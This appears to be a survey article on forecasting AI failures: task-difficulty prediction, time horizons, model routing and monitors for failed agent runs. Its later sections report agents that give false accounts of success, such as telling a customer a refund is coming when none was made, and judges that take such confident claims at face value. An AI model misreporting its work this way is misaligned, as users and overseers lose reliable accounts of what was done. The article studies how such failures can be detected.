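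Ge and colleagues also tested the reverse case, predicting how a new agent would do on familiar tasks. The agent paired a known model with a known scaffold (the tools and instructions around the model) for the first time. On SWE-bench Verified, each task's success rate among other agents predicted the new agent's results with an AUROC of 0.852. That is about as good as the forecasts from reading the task and its solution, though the test data differed. Adding an estimate of the new agent's ability raised the AUROC to 0.930. This estimate, made before the agent had attempted any task, was about as accurate as one based on its results on ten randomly chosen tasks.

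### What ranking the agents contributes

Krsteski and Meyer (2026) point out in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* that AUROC can be high even if a predictor uses no information about the tasks. In item response theory, a run's score is the agent's ability minus the task's difficulty. If the predictor assigns every task the same difficulty, scores differ only by ability, and the AUROC is the chance that a random success came from a stronger agent than a random failure did.

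Suppose a strong agent solves 80 of its 100 tasks, a weak agent solves 20 of its 100, and a forecast scores each task only by the agent's overall ability. Pairing every failure with every success gives 10,000 pairs. The forecast ranks 6,400 of them correctly, because the weak agent failed and the strong one succeeded. It ranks 400 incorrectly and ties on 3,200, for an AUROC of 0.80. A company that uses only the strong agent would get an AUROC of 0.50 from the same forecast, because every task would have the same score.

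Krsteski and Meyer measured this effect on 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, which 497 agents had attempted in various combinations. Giving every task the same difficulty produced an AUROC of 0.715. Giving each task its benchmark's average difficulty raised the AUROC to 0.806, although this method can't distinguish between tasks in the same benchmark. Using difficulties fitted to the actual results raised it to 0.937.

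This doesn't overturn the result of Ge and colleagues, who reported a similar baseline of 0.718. But what their predictor learned about the tasks should be measured by its improvement over 0.718, not over 0.5. This may also help explain why Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues got only 0.616 from issue text and repository names on SWE-rebench, where all the runs came from one model, so there were no agents to rank.

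To remove the effect, Krsteski and Meyer compared tasks only with others in the same benchmark. They calculated the rank correlation between predicted and fitted difficulty, which is 0 when the two orderings are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. One set of features measured how uncertain a small language model was about each next token in a written analysis of the task. The full predictor combined these measurements from five models with embeddings and other features.

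| Predictor | Rank correlation, familiar benchmarks | Rank correlation, new benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the task description | 0.086 | 0.101 |
| Embedding | 0.107 | 0.017 |
| One model's uncertainty | 0.193 | 0.137 |
| All features | 0.399 | 0.225 |

They also calculated how often a predictor picks the harder of two tasks from the same benchmark, where guessing is right half the time. With all the features, a regression was right 68% of the time on familiar benchmarks and 60% on new ones. A random forest did equally well on familiar benchmarks but was right only 55% of the time on new ones. Results varied so much between new benchmarks that this gap could be chance, but the results give no reason to prefer the random forest, which is the more flexible method.

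So the learned predictors contain only a little information about new tasks. Krsteski and Meyer defend them because they use fewer tokens than repeated runs. For 100 tasks, they estimate that computing their features would take about 4 million tokens, while ten runs per task would take 100 million. At that rate, a single run per task would take 10 million, only two and a half times as much as the prediction, and would also solve some of the tasks. Prediction is more worthwhile when runs are longer than the 100,000 tokens assumed here or when a failed attempt does damage.

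Once agents have tried the tasks, comparing their results with predicted difficulty may help identify flawed tasks. Agents solved one SWE-bench Verified task only 9% of the time, though its predicted difficulty was about average. An OpenAI audit had found that its instructions left out necessary information. Another task was easier than predicted, and the audit had cited it as an example of contamination, meaning that models may have seen the answer in training. These are only two examples, but they illustrate a limit of base rates. A high failure rate predicts further failures equally well whether a task is difficult or impossible, so it doesn't show which is the case.

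### Reading the prompt of a single model

A predictor that covers only one model can't benefit from ranking agents. In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) tested such predictors with 41 language models, the most accurate of which was a 2024 version of GPT-4o. For each model, they trained 12 predictors using its results on MMLU-Pro, a set of 11,383 exam-style questions. The predictors forecast whether the model would answer new questions correctly, using only numerical summaries of each question's text.

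One measure Pacchiardi and colleagues use is Winkler's score, a transformed Brier score that works much like a skill score with the model's average success rate as the reference. Most of the 492 combinations of model and predictor scored slightly above or below 0. The few good ones reached about 0.15, with AUROCs near 0.7. Small language models that they fine-tuned to make these predictions were not competitive even with these predictors. For most of the models, then, forecasting the overall base rate worked about as well as any predictor that used the question.

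They also measured what share of questions a model could keep if a predictor screened out the ones the model would probably get wrong. The best combinations did well at a target of 80% accuracy, but that target required little screening because the most accurate model already answered 75% of the questions correctly. At a target of 90%, the share of questions kept fell drastically.

The predictors did worse when Pacchiardi and colleagues applied them, without retraining, to unfamiliar tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 5,761 reasoning problems. The predictors could keep a smaller share of questions at a given accuracy, and the combinations that did best on MMLU-Pro did not do best on BIG-Bench Hard. A team that chooses a predictor by its results on familiar questions could therefore choose the wrong one for new work.

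### Hidden states before the answer begins

Researchers can also apply a probe to the model's hidden states after it has read a question but before it writes anything. In the agent replays, early probes could barely distinguish successful runs of a task from failed ones. Prediction is easier on new questions, because the probe only has to separate hard questions from easy ones.

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, compared such probes with two simple baselines, a regression on the words in the question and one on the question's length. These are some of their average AUROCs on three sets of maths problems:

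| Model | Accuracy | Probe | Words | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 72.4% | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 52.5% | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

The probe usually won by a wide margin, although question length was the better predictor for the general-purpose Qwen model. One of the three sets has only 30 test questions, so small differences there mean little. On coding problems the margin was narrower, with AUROCs of up to 0.91 for the probes and 0.86 for the words alone. Lugoloobi and colleagues did not include a table of failure rates by topic, which would have been a harder baseline to beat than length.

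The probe became less accurate as GPT-OSS reasoned more before answering. A more flexible probe still reached 0.76 at the highest reasoning setting, so some of the information was there in a less accessible form. But a hidden state recorded before the reasoning starts can't reflect mistakes or corrections the model makes later. This matters for agents because they may work for hours after reading their instructions.

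Other results on short answers are similar. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.881 for code that had to pass a set of tests, against 0.657 for prompt length. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) found that probes trained on trivia questions also worked on other sets of factual questions, where they beat the models' stated confidence. Lugoloobi and colleagues report that the AUROC of these probes fell to between 0.6 and 0.7 on school maths problems.

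Lugoloobi and colleagues also had difficulty ratings for 4,000 competition problems, based on secondary-school students' results. Probes predicted these ratings (rank correlations of at least 0.83) better than they predicted the model's own success rate (at most 0.64). As GPT-OSS did more reasoning, it wrote more on problems that students found hard, even when it could solve them reliably. What is hard for people can therefore differ from what is hard for a model, which is a problem for the simplest way of predicting failure on a new task.

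### The time a person needs

That method uses one variable, the time a skilled person would take to do the task. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, uses it to measure each model's time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to turn a horizon into a forecast in Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of human work the task contains. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive material:

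chance of success = 0.5^(task length ÷ half-life)

An agent's half-life is the same as its 50% time horizon. An agent with a half-life of one hour has a 50% chance of success on a one-hour task, 25% on a two-hour task and about 6% on a four-hour task. To have an 80% chance, it needs a task of 19 minutes or less. METR measured similar figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 50% success at 59 minutes and 80% at 15 minutes.

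Ord's explanation is that a long task is a chain of smaller ones and that the agent fails if it fails any of them. A constant risk would also mean that agents rarely recover from earlier mistakes. In February 2026, he revised the model in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after an analysis by Gus Hamilton found that the risk per minute falls as the task gets longer. Hamilton's version adds an exponent k:

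chance of success = 0.5^((task length ÷ horizon)^k)

With k = 1, this is the original model. Hamilton's estimates for AI agents cluster around 0.6. For an agent with a one-hour horizon, the two versions give:

| Task length | Success, constant risk | Success, falling risk (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 98% | 91% |
| 15 minutes | 84% | 74% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% |

The choice of curve matters most for tasks that must almost never fail. For a 99% success rate, the agent would be limited to tasks of 52 seconds under constant risk and 3 seconds under falling risk. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a limit about 20 times as long as his. Ord concludes that nobody knows how long tasks can be at that level of reliability.

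Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 software tasks to check how well the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty for AI. It predicted difficulty well overall, but among tasks that take 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult. With a half-life of 15 minutes, Ord's formula would give success rates of 87% on a 3-minute task and 25% on a 30-minute one, though the two are about equally hard. A base-rate table with a few bands of task length would avoid this error.

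Task length also leaves out a lot about individual tasks. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if only length mattered, a model's repeated attempts at a task would all have the same outcome in about 60% of cases. The actual figure was 83%, so tasks of the same length must differ in how hard they are for a given model. A learned predictor could in principle detect some of those differences.

In Krsteski and Meyer's data, the rank correlation between human time and task difficulty averaged 0.46 on benchmarks left out of the fit, about twice the 0.225 that their learned predictor achieved on new benchmarks. The comparison is rough because only 1,676 of the tasks have recorded human times, and the correlation varied a lot between benchmarks. Nguyen and Fithian cite work that found only a weak link between human time and AI success on video understanding and on a broad range of economically relevant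 tasks.

The comparison also favours human time because people had already done most of those tasks. For a new task, someone has to guess how long it would take a person. Even METR had to use an expert's estimate for 29% of its tasks, because too few of the people it tested had succeeded or their times were unusable.

### Extrapolating to longer tasks

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November 2026 update added much longer tasks to its original chart, which showed horizons doubling every four months. At that pace, failure rates by task length go out of date quickly. If a model has a 27-hour horizon and its successor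 doubles it, the failure rate on a 27-hour task falls from 50% to 29% under constant risk, or to 37% with k = 0.6. The one-variable method is easy to update because a new model requires only a new horizon.

Using the horizon for much longer tasks is riskier. A month of full-time work is about 160 hours. With a 27-hour horizon, the chance of success on such a task is about 2% under constant risk and 13% with k = 0.6. We can't tell from the data which is right, because the tasks Nguyen and Fithian analysed stop at about 30 hours. They also warn that beyond that point difficulty might climb steeply or level off, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes.

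Errors in the human times matter too. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's earlier data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, but the horizons themselves were less certain. If METR's human testers were systematically faster or slower than typical skilled workers, by about as much as individuals differ from each other, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The trend is therefore more certain than any single forecast of success that relies on a horizon.

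The most serious objection concerns the reference class, because METR's horizons come largely from software tasks that a program can grade, and AI companies can train models directly on such tasks. METR's update also included work that requires judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

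*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with data on work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These estimates convert scores on a broader index of AI capability into METR horizons, so the conversion may explain part of the gap. If an agent's real 80% horizon on a company's work is one hour but the company uses a benchmark figure of 33 hours, it would expect 7% of ten-hour tasks to fail, while the actual rate would be 89%, assuming a constant risk of failure over time. The company could detect an error that large from a few dozen of its own past runs, with rough estimates of how long each task would have taken a person.

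## Choosing which model answers: fixed tables against learned routers

A company that can use several AI models must choose which one answers each query. A router makes this choice, usually from the text of the query alone. Routing is failure prediction for several models at once, because a good choice depends on which models would fail on the query and whether a cheap one would succeed.

A router needs to know how much the expensive model would help on a query, not just that the query is hard. In item response theory, suppose a cheap model has ability 0 and an expensive one has ability 2. On a query of difficulty 1, they succeed 27% and 73% of the time, so the choice matters a lot. On a query of difficulty 5, they succeed 1% and 5% of the time, and on a query of difficulty −3, 95% and 99%. In both cases the expensive model adds only about 4 percentage points.

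The simplest alternative to a router is to send every query to the best single model, the one with the highest overall accuracy. A fixed table assigns one model to each type of task, based on past failure rates. Researchers usually measure the upper limit on routing accuracy with a hindsight oracle, which counts a query as solved if any model in the pool answered it correctly. The oracle gap is the difference in accuracy between the best single model and the oracle.

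### A table chosen from 294 questions

Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, gave 14 models the same 98 questions in Korean, English and Hindi, for 294 in total. The questions covered seven task types, including maths, coding and tool use. Each model answered every question twice under identical settings, and Lee counted a question as correct only if both answers were right. The table assigns one model to each of the 21 combinations of task type and language.

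| Choice of model | Correct, out of 294 | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 for everything (best single model) | 245 | $7.69 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash for everything | 244 | $0.47 |
| Lee's table | 262 | $3.33 |
| Cheaper table, with Grok 4.3 for all coding | 259 | $0.51 |
| Hindsight oracle | 274 | – |

The oracle gap was 29 questions. Choosing the most accurate model for each task type closed 21 of them, and also splitting by language closed two more, so a learned router could gain at most six. Lee accepted a few more errors to save money, so the final table scores slightly lower than the most accurate one.

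Much of the saving was available without any table. Gemini 3.7 Flash alone got one fewer question right than Opus, at 6% of the cost. The cheaper table got 15 more questions right than Gemini and cost about four cents more. Lee's own table costs more mainly because it sends Korean coding questions to Claude Fable 5, which accounts for 88% of the bill.

Lee used the same 294 questions to choose the table and to score it, and settled two of the selection rules after seeing the results. Each cell compares 14 models on only 14 questions, so luck can decide which model wins. Suppose every model had an independent 85% chance of answering each question correctly. A table of each cell's winners would then appear to get about 289 questions right, and the best single model about 260, but both would get about 250 right on 294 new questions. Real models tend to fail on the same questions, so Lee's scores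 are less inflated than this, but the data can't show how much of the table's 17-question lead over Opus would remain on new questions. Each task type also came from a single dataset, so the table may reflect quirks of the datasets rather than differences between task types.

Between the two runs, 5.37% of the 4,116 model-question pairs changed from right to wrong or vice versa. Lee therefore treats small differences, including the six leftover questions, as unresolved. The changes cast less doubt on the 17-question lead, because changes in opposite directions mostly cancel out in a total. Opus, for example, got 249 questions right in one run and 252 in the other.

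### Routers on fresh questions

In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 21 routing methods on five collections of queries. The top five methods differed by only 0.22 percentage points on average. One method, KMeans, is close to a fixed table, but a program makes the categories by grouping similar queries. It averaged 76.8%, against 77.0% for the best router. This is better evidence for tables than Lee's result, because the test queries were not used in training.

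The best routers were still 11 to 30 points below the oracle, which was 11.4 to 37.2 points above the best single model. The difference between these gaps puts the best router ahead of the best single model by about 0.1 points on a collection called RouterBench and 6.7 points on EmbedLLM, which has by far the largest pool, with 112 models. On the other three collections, the margin was probably one to two points, judging by the scores of weak routers that seem to have picked the same model every time.

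Lu and colleagues think the methods converge because they mostly learn which models are good overall. Queries that few models got right were a minority of each collection but accounted for 53% to 81% of the routers' shortfall. Leading routers sometimes chose different models for up to 70% of queries yet had nearly the same accuracy, because their wins and losses cancelled out. Increasing the training set from 23,027 to 302,371 queries, along with using larger text encoders and more thorough training, raised the accuracy of eight routers by an average of only 1.24 points.

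*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten routers using 33 models and 21 datasets. In the part with 13 flagship models, GPT-5 was the best single model, averaging about 65.6% accuracy. The best routers could improve on this by up to 4% (about 2.6 percentage points) or match it at up to 31.7% lower cost. The commercial router OpenRouter was 24.7% less accurate than GPT-5, even though it could choose GPT-5.

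The published results for each dataset are enough to calculate what a fixed table would have achieved. Using the most accurate model for each of the ten datasets gives an average accuracy of 68.8%, 3.2 points higher than GPT-5. More than half of that gain comes from one set of software issues, of which GPT-5 solved 15.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 34.6%. Another table matches GPT-5's average accuracy for 58% less money. Over half of that saving comes from sending Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of academic questions, to a cheap model that gets 9% right instead of 26%, a drop that users with such questions might not accept.

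Both tables have the advantage of hindsight and require knowing which dataset a query came from. But the routers may do little more than recognise the dataset. In a separate test with 20 small models, Li, Zhang and colleagues found that the leading routers did about as well as a table that assigns one model to each dataset.

### A base rate from similar queries

A router can also build a separate reference class for each query. Li (2025), in *Rethinking Predictive LLM Routing*, studied k-nearest neighbours, a method that turns the new query into an embedding and finds the k past queries with the most similar embeddings. It averages each model's recorded scores and costs on those queries, then picks the model with the highest value of

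average score − λ × average cost

where λ sets how much accuracy the user would give up to save money.

Suppose a cheap model failed on four of the 20 past queries most similar to a new one, and an expensive model failed on two. The method forecasts failure rates of 20% and 10%. These are base rates, and those 20 queries are the reference class. The rates are uncertain, as they are for any narrow reference class, and here the 10-point difference depends on only two answers.

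Li compared this lookup with linear models, neural networks and more elaborate designs on text and image tasks. When well tuned, the lookup matched the learned routers and often beat them. Li's explanation is that similar queries tend to suit the same models, so a local average captures most of what a trained router could learn. The result shows that a second learned model on top of the embeddings adds little, but the lookup still relies on a neural network to produce those embeddings, so hand-made categories might not do as well.

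Lu and colleagues found the same thing on their five collections, where nearest neighbours averaged 76.95% and the best of the 21 methods averaged 77.01%. With the larger training set and encoder, the lookup reached 69.4% on their own collection, equal to the average of the eight fully retrained routers.

### Commercial routers against a coin toss

Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, tested six commercial routers in 14 settings on 800 questions. The baseline chose randomly between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5, with probabilities set so that its average cost matched the router's. The routers were 1.0 to 10.5 points less accurate than this baseline, although the smallest difference was within sampling error.

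A coin toss uses no information about the query, so its advantage came from the choice of models. Gemini was only 1.6 points less accurate than Opus and cost 96% less, while most routers spread queries over many models that were worse value. Limiting the coin toss to models that each router could use did not change the result.

Wang, White and colleagues also used 2,508 training questions to choose a model for each of 17 datasets, then tested this fixed table on the 800 other questions. The table beat random mixing at the two lowest budgets. But when they charged every answer at its model's average price, it tied with random mixing or did worse. Under actual prices, a method can look efficient by using the expensive model on questions with short answers, which cost less.

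This result is much less favourable to tables than Lee's, possibly in part because the models in this pool barely specialised, which limited what a table could gain. Even given the exact difficulty of each question, a router that sent harder questions to stronger models gained at most one point from having more than two models. On SPROUT, an older and more varied pool, choosing a model by dataset did better than choosing by difficulty.

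### How much of the oracle gap is luck

The oracle gets credit after every model has answered, whereas a router has to commit to one model beforehand. Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, illustrates the difference with ten models that each have a 10% chance of answering a question correctly. If they answer independently, the chance that at least one is right is

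1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

A router that knew each model's exact chance of being right would still be right only 10% of the time, whichever model it chose. The other 55 points in the oracle's score come from having ten attempts instead of one.

To measure this effect, Chen used 30 recorded answers to each question from each of 11 models. Chen treated the models' answers as independent and compared the oracle with the best possible router, which always knows which model is most likely to answer each question correctly. The oracle scored 0.4 points higher on a set of school maths problems, 3.5 points higher on harder maths and 5.1 points higher on graduate-level science. A real router would do worse than the best possible one.

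*Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban, 2026) compared five versions of one model that differed only in their random training seed, and found that luck accounts for most of their oracle gap. Redistributing the answers among the versions, which removes any real specialisation, reproduced 0.096 of the 0.113 gap.

Noise in single answers doesn't explain every gap, however. Lu and colleagues collected ten answers per model to each of 5,000 queries and marked a model as correct on a query if most of its answers were right. The oracle's accuracy fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%, and about 93% of its lead over the best router remained. But a majority vote counts a model that is right 60% of the time as always right, so no router is guaranteed to reach even the lower figure.

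A right answer can also be repeatable but impossible to predict from the query. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) tested eight small models under settings that removed random variation from their answers, and found oracle gaps of 9.7 to 30.7 points on four benchmarks. Three of the benchmarks are multiple choice. If eight models guessed independently on a question with four options, at least one would be right 90% of the time, and nothing in the question would show which one.

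The best router in that test closed 7.5% to 14.4% of the gap, which raised accuracy by 1.4 to 2.6 points. After correcting for having tried 11 methods, Shihab and colleagues could not confirm that the best one beat the best single model. Their intervals started at zero and had upper ends of 12 to 21 points, so with samples of 200 to 300 questions they could not rule out a large gain either.

### Where routing helps

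A small gain can still be worthwhile, because 2.6 points means 26,000 more correct answers per million queries and a nearest-neighbour lookup takes little compute. The gains are larger when the models have different strengths and the query indicates which strength it needs. When Cakiroglu and colleagues used a training method that produced real specialists, a router helped, but only when they required high reliability. In a control test with predictable specialisation, a router closed about half the oracle gap.

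*VidRouteBench* (2026) tested routing for video generation, where the options included cheaper and more expensive settings. Choosing the best option for each prompt on one run and scoring it on another preserved 47% of the oracle gap, so about that much of the gap was repeatable. Routers trained on the real results gained 0.188 on the benchmark's quality scale, compared with 0.010 for routers trained on shuffled results. The same analysis found almost no predictable specialisation among 12 closed language models. The paper's explanation is that a prompt often shows whether a cheap setting will be good enough, but rarely which of several general-purpose models will do best.

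## Detecting which finished runs failed

A router has to predict failure before any model has answered. A monitor can read the whole record of a finished run, but it may still be hard to tell whether the run failed. In what researchers call a silent failure, an agent stops before finishing the job, raises no error and reports success. For example, an airline's AI agent might tell a customer that a refund is on its way when the database contains no refund, and nobody notices until the customer complains.

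A monitor's task can be detection, which is determining whether a run failed, or step attribution, which is identifying the step where it went wrong. Detection shows a team which work to redo, and attribution helps developers find the cause. In both tasks, rules that use none of the agent's text can score surprisingly well.

### The last-step rule

In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif studied both tasks on tau-bench, where agents serve simulated airline and retail customers. A run succeeds if it leaves the right entries in the database. On three sets of failed runs by Llama models, a rule that always names the last step as the point of failure was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. A method that used the models' internal activations was right 31%, 53% and 12%.

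The rule does well because the label usually falls on the last step. Most of these agents failed by giving up while they could still have finished the task, so no single action caused the failure. In that case, the convention is to label the step where the agent gave up. On one set, a language-model judge that didn't know this convention matched the label 41% of the time. When Naagarajan and Streif explained the convention to it, its accuracy rose to 85%, close to the rule's 88%.

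Replaying a run can show whether it has a decisive step, after which the correct remaining actions would no longer produce the right database. A program checks for this after each step. Of 596 failures, only 66 (11%) had a decisive step. In a smaller set of 38 failures where replay confirmed one, the best rule based on position was right 44% of the time, compared with 42.5% for random guessing. Random guessing does this well because many of the runs have only a few steps.

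Position rules are also weaker when people label the mistake that led to the failure. Who&When contains failed runs by teams of agents, labeled in this way. On its 126 shorter runs, always naming the first step is right 16% of the time, and always naming the second is right 26% of the time. The best result in the original paper was 25%, no better than always naming the second step, but later systems reached up to 52%.

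Current models clearly beat these rules by reading the run, although they still miss about half of the decisive steps in shorter runs and more in longer ones. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested five closed models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The models identified the decisive step in 43% to 52% of the shorter runs. On longer runs they identified it in 25% to 39%, compared with about 13% for the best fixed position. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CatchBench*, found that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 identified it in 45% to 50% of the shorter runs.

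Small models' hidden states may contain more of this information than their written answers do. Zheng and colleagues trained probes on the hidden states of seven open models, and the probes identified the right step in 37% to 48% of the shorter runs. The same models' written answers were right at most 24% of the time. But only the probes were trained on labelled runs, so part of the gap may come from learning how the benchmark assigns its labels.

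### Errors that researchers inject

Researchers often create labelled failures by inserting an error into a run, because they then know exactly where it went wrong. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, checked whether such errors are unusually easy to spot. They used 468 failed runs and two classifiers. Each classifier scored every turn separately and picked the most suspicious one. The structure classifier used only a turn's position, its length, who produced it and whether it contained markers for a thought or an action. The word classifier used the turn's text.

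| Classifier | Natural failures (320 runs) | Injected failures (148 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 63.1% | 44.6% |
| Words | 58.1% | 64.2% |

The structure classifier did at least as well as the word classifier on natural failures, but reading the words added almost 20 points on injected ones. Comparing predictors on injected failures could therefore favour a learned predictor that would be no better on the failures agents produce by themselves.

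Reading the whole run can still help with natural failures. In a related test, GPT-4.1 found the faulty turn in 54.5% of 55 natural failures, while a word classifier that saw one turn at a time found it in 20%. The word classifier did better on the test's 108 injected failures, finding the faulty turn in 65.7% against GPT-4.1's 48.1%. Each was right on 82 of the 163 failures overall, so the tie came from the test's mix of natural and injected failures.

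Injecting an error can also leave traces in a run's format. In 311 runs of a text-game agent called ALFAgent, the agent's written reasoning almost always stopped at the injected error, so picking the last step with any reasoning found the error in 310 of them. Xu and Gao fine-tuned small language models on these labels, and the models reached 99.7% to 100% accuracy, compared with 59% for GPT-4.1 without such training. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the steps after the error, the fine-tuned models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points and GPT-4.1's fell by four. The fine-tuned models had relied heavily on where the reasoning stopped, a clue that would not exist in ordinary work.

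### Run length against internal activations

Naagarajan and Streif tested failure detection on 660 tau-bench runs, of which only 64 succeeded. They compared simple counts, a language-model judge and two measures of how unusual a run looks.

| Signal | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's probability of answering that the run failed | 0.433 | 0.358–0.501 |
| Unusual wording | 0.551 | 0.480–0.624 |
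| Length of the transcript | 0.640 | 0.564–0.723 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 | 0.652–0.777 |
| Unusual internal activations | 0.787 | 0.708–0.857 |

The activation method records the agent's internal state just before each action. It then calculates the average and normal spread of each number in that state across successful runs. A new run's score is the distance of its most unusual step from those averages. The method requires runs known to be successful and access to the model's internals, but no examples of failure.

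The learned signal beat transcript length by 0.147, a gap very unlikely to be chance. It beat the number of steps by only 0.071, and the two intervals overlap, so that result is less certain. The comparison left out each task's failure rate in other attempts, which had easily beaten the monitors in the replays. The learned signal's AUROC of 0.787 is also pooled across tasks, so some of it may come from recognising hard tasks.

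The activation method did worse when failures were most silent. Among runs in which no tool returned an error, its AUROC was 0.624 (interval 0.523 to 0.720).

Run length is an unreliable baseline because its relationship to failure changes between settings. In the tau-bench data, failed airline runs were longer than successful ones, but failed retail runs were slightly shorter. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that coding agents' failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer on average.

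*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) helps explain this with 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the same 500 software issues. Failed runs tended to be longer when comparing one agent's runs across issues, but shorter when comparing different agents on the same issue. Length therefore partly reflects the difficulty of the task. In the comparison between agents, it may also reflect how they work, because agents that gather more context and test their work more tend to succeed more often, and this extra work can lengthen their runs.

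A baseline that handles length badly can also make a complex method look useful. Zhao and colleagues added measurements of how each step depends on earlier ones to a predictor based on run size. On one set of coding runs, this raised AUROC by 0.147 when the size baseline assumed a straight-line relationship, but changed it by −0.005 (interval −0.026 to 0.015) when the baseline allowed a curve. On tau-bench, the gain was about 0.045 with either baseline.

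### Judges that believe the agent

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied false success, in which an agent claims to have finished a task that it has not. Of 9,876 customer-service runs by eight model families, 1,730 failed, and 616 of those were false successes. False successes made up nearly half of the failures in airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result.

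Advani tested whether five language-model judges could distinguish false successes from real ones. None exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 under any of the instructions tested, even with the full task specification. The judges tended to treat confident closing messages as evidence of success. The best result, 0.640, came from a judge that wasn't given the closing message.

Simple classifiers did much better. On tasks absent from training, a logistic regression on words and word pairs reached 0.849, and a fine-tuned neural network with 184 million parameters reached 0.827. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in personal apps, the classifiers used the agent's sequence of program calls to distinguish false successes from failures the agent had reported. The regression scored 0.915 and the network 0.923.

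The regression is a learned predictor with up to 30,000 features, so its near-tie with the network doesn't support base-rate tables. It also depends on vocabulary specific to its training area. When Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to about 0.70. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new area raised the AUROC to between 0.79 and 0.83.

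Advani reports that if people review the most suspicious 10% of runs, a classifier finds 72% of the false successes and the best judge finds 13%. These figures aren't comparable because false successes made up 7% of runs in the classifier's test (0.10 × 0.50/0.72) and 45% in the judge's (0.10 × 0.58/0.13). Each calculation multiplies the share of runs reviewed by the share of those that were false successes, then divides by the share of false successes found. At 45%, even a perfect judge can find only 22% of the false successes by selecting 10% of the runs. The AUROCs are better evidence that the classifier did better.

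Advani's judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have overtaken. Judges have also done better in other settings. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), judges chosen for their results on other benchmarks were right about 86% to 92% of the time on five sets of phone tasks. They had access to screenshots but still missed changes that left no visible sign. Accuracy depends on how many runs succeeded, so these figures can't be compared directly with an AUROC of 0.65.

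A judge can inspect the result instead of relying on the agent's account of it. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, built a system that lists a task's requirements, then examines files and runs tests in the environment the agent left behind. They tested it on 36 command-line tasks, each with five attempts, some that had passed and some that had failed. Past failure rates can't distinguish between these five attempts, because they are all at the same task.

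The system put a passing attempt first on 30 of 36 tasks, compared with 24 for a judge that used the same model but read only the transcript. However, Sun and colleagues gave credit if any attempt tied for first place had passed, so a system that gave all five attempts the same verdict would have scored 36. Since their system has only a few possible verdicts, ties may account for some of its lead.

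### The rule that flags everything

If nearly all the runs in a test failed, a monitor can look accurate by calling every run a failure. The judge in Naagarajan and Streif's detection test labelled 99% of the runs as failures. Since 90% of the runs had failed, about 90% of its verdicts would have been right even if it had learned nothing.

The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, also rewards this rule. Flagging everything catches every failure, so recall is 1 and precision equals the share of runs that failed, p:

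F1 of flagging everything = 2p ÷ (1 + p)

If 75% of runs failed, the rule scores 0.86. If 1% failed, it scores 0.02.

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) found a judge that matched the rule in practice. The test set had 100 clean runs of a simulated support desk and 300 faulty ones, each made by injecting a single fault into a correct run. The judge, a small language model, flagged 397 of the 400 runs. It caught 99% of the faults but also flagged every clean run, and its F1 was 0.85.

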